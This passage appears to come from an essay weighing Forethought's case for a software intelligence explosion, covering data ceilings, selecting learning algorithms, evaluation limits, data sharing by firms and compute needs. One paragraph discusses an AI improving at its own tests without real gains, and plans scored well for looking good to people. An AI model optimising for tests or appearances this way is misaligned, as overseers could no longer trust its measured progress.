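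Forethought also describes a *human-quality ceiling* on training data. Developers have so far improved their data mostly by extracting what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay experts for worked examples and turn existing software into practice tasks. These methods don't produce data better than the best human work. To go further, AI has to create better examples itself, for instance by spending a long time on a problem and then training a new model to reach the same answer quickly. This is harder, but reinforcement learning already produces some superhuman data. Software progress may not have slowed in areas where the data are already close to the ceiling, which would suggest that the ceiling has only a small effect on progress.

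Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to be a problem in this phase, because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. It would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

They could slow progress without stopping its acceleration. If every doubling takes 50% longer, all the times in the earlier formula increase by half, but b stays the same. This assumes the handicap is equally large at every step. If it grows by 20% with each doubling, a ratio of 0.9 becomes 1.08 and progress no longer accelerates, while a ratio of 0.7 becomes 0.84 and progress still accelerates. The handicap might grow as each new method moves further from anything people have written about, or shrink as models become better learners. Forethought gives good reasons to expect a delay, but they don't show that its size would stay constant.

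### Choosing a learner inside a data centre

Forethought's argument depends most on the claim that learning algorithms work in new fields even when trained models don't. AlphaZero's algorithm learned several board games. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, yet people can learn string theory. If automated researchers find an algorithm that learns efficiently from digital tasks, Forethought expects it to work in factories and offices too.

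These examples show that an algorithm can learn in a new field, but not how efficiently. AlphaZero needed an enormous number of matches to master each game. EfficientZero V2 far outscored people at Breakout but never scored in Freeway, so even on the same console, an algorithm can be very efficient when rewards are frequent and useless when they are rare.

Reed objects that researchers in an isolated data centre couldn't tell which learner is better. Evolution tested human learning on a wide variety of real problems, and he doesn't see how AI could judge a new learning algorithm without a similar variety. He imagines Claude 8 testing whether its latest algorithm has made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. It has a test called Become-POTUS, but no access to real voters. He expects an AI in this position to keep improving at its tests without getting better at much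 else.

Part of this problem is simple luck, which more testing can fix. Suppose researchers try 1,000 equally good algorithms on 100 tasks, and each has a 50% chance of solving any given task. The scores vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 5 percentage points

Suppose automated researchers test 1,000 learning algorithms on 100 tasks, and each algorithm has a 50% chance of solving each task. The luckiest will typically score about 66%, which is 3.2 standard deviations above average, but it will do no better than the others on new tasks. With 10,000 tasks, luck would typically add only 1.6 points to the top score, and automated researchers could probably make that many tasks.

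More tasks don't help if they all differ from real work in the same way. If every test in the data centre gives feedback within minutes, the researchers may choose an algorithm that fails when feedback takes months. Similarly, the mask that marked the surgical robot's instrument hardly seemed to matter in the simulator, but the real robot mostly failed without it.

Forethought proposes testing transfer directly. Researchers would develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then check whether it can also learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, confusing government IT systems and a few physical tasks. They would repeat this until they found an algorithm that transfers well. They could also test it on a real job inside the company, AI research itself. Human learning is a precedent for such transfer, since people can learn mathematics even though evolution did not select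 for that ability.

This helps answer Reed's objection, because choosing a learner takes much less real data than training one. A company can find out whether an algorithm can learn warehouse work in three months by running it in one warehouse for three months. But if each round of improvements requires such a test, the company can complete only four rounds a year, and a test of long-term management would take longer. Reed's argument is therefore a good reason to expect delays, but a weaker reason to think that automated researchers can't find an efficient learner.

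Evaluation gets harder once AI surpasses the people who design its tests. Forethought argues that setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. This is true of a mathematical proof or a faster program. But checking a plan to end a war may be as hard as devising one. A marking scheme written by people would reward plans that look good to people. Researchers in a data centre could then reliably improve only the skills for which a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce.

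### Persuading companies to share their data

In the third phase, the efficient learner still needs examples of each job. Forethought thinks recordings of workers could supply these within months, but is more worried that companies will withhold the recordings to protect trade secrets.

Besides exclusive deals, Forethought suggests paying a firm more than its secrets are worth to it. Suppose a firm expects to earn $50 million from its secret methods over the coming years, and an AI that knows them would be worth $1 million to each of 200 other firms. The AI company could pay the firm $100 million, perhaps in its own shares, and still profit.

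Either deal could fail. Some chief executives would rather run their company than sell it, or might hold out for a higher price. Firms may not trust the AI company to keep its promises, and employees have good reason to resist recording their work for the system that will replace them. Laws may also restrict the use of customer data for a while. Forethought replies that in a competitive industry, once one firm uses AI, the others can't refuse it for long.

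It guesses that, in such industries, AI will learn to automate most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion. That is plausible for accountancy or online retail, where customers can switch to a cheaper firm, but less so for hospitals, armies and ministries, which can refuse for years without going out of business. Reed therefore thinks that organisations with useful data have far more power than they realise. He suggests that AI companies might instead enter one industry after another and run the businesses themselves.

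The one-year guess also concerns automating work, not surpassing the best people at it, which recordings alone can't teach.

### A brain-like method or more computing

Forethought's arguments don't depend on how the efficient learner works, but how much computing it needs could change the outcome. Steven Byrnes expects a different method, closer to how the brain learns, that would need little computing. The brain, which runs on about 20 watts, shows that this is physically possible. The LessWrong writer who debated driving with him expects efficiency to come from methods more like today's and to require more computing.

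If Byrnes is right, the efficient learner could appear with little warning. METR's time horizons and Anthropic's index measure today's kind of AI, so neither would show progress on a different method. A small research group might find such a method before the large companies do, and a shortage of chips would hardly delay it. Automated researchers might not help much, however, because the method would be so unlike those in their training data.

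If the LessWrong writer is right, a software intelligence explosion faces a more serious obstacle, because by definition it has to rely mostly on the chips a company already has. Chips used to give a learner more computing per sample can't also run automated researchers or other experiments. Forethought acknowledges the related problem that some algorithmic improvements only work well in larger training runs, so progress might be half as fast if the computing for each run stopped growing.

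That would halve r, a measure of how well research effort turns into better software. For progress to accelerate without more chips, r must be greater than 1. If r is 1.6 while computing grows, it would fall to 0.8, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Forethought considers it very plausible that this could prevent a software intelligence explosion, but classes the problem as a shortage of computing rather than data. The two shortages are hard to separate for a learner that saves data by using more computing.
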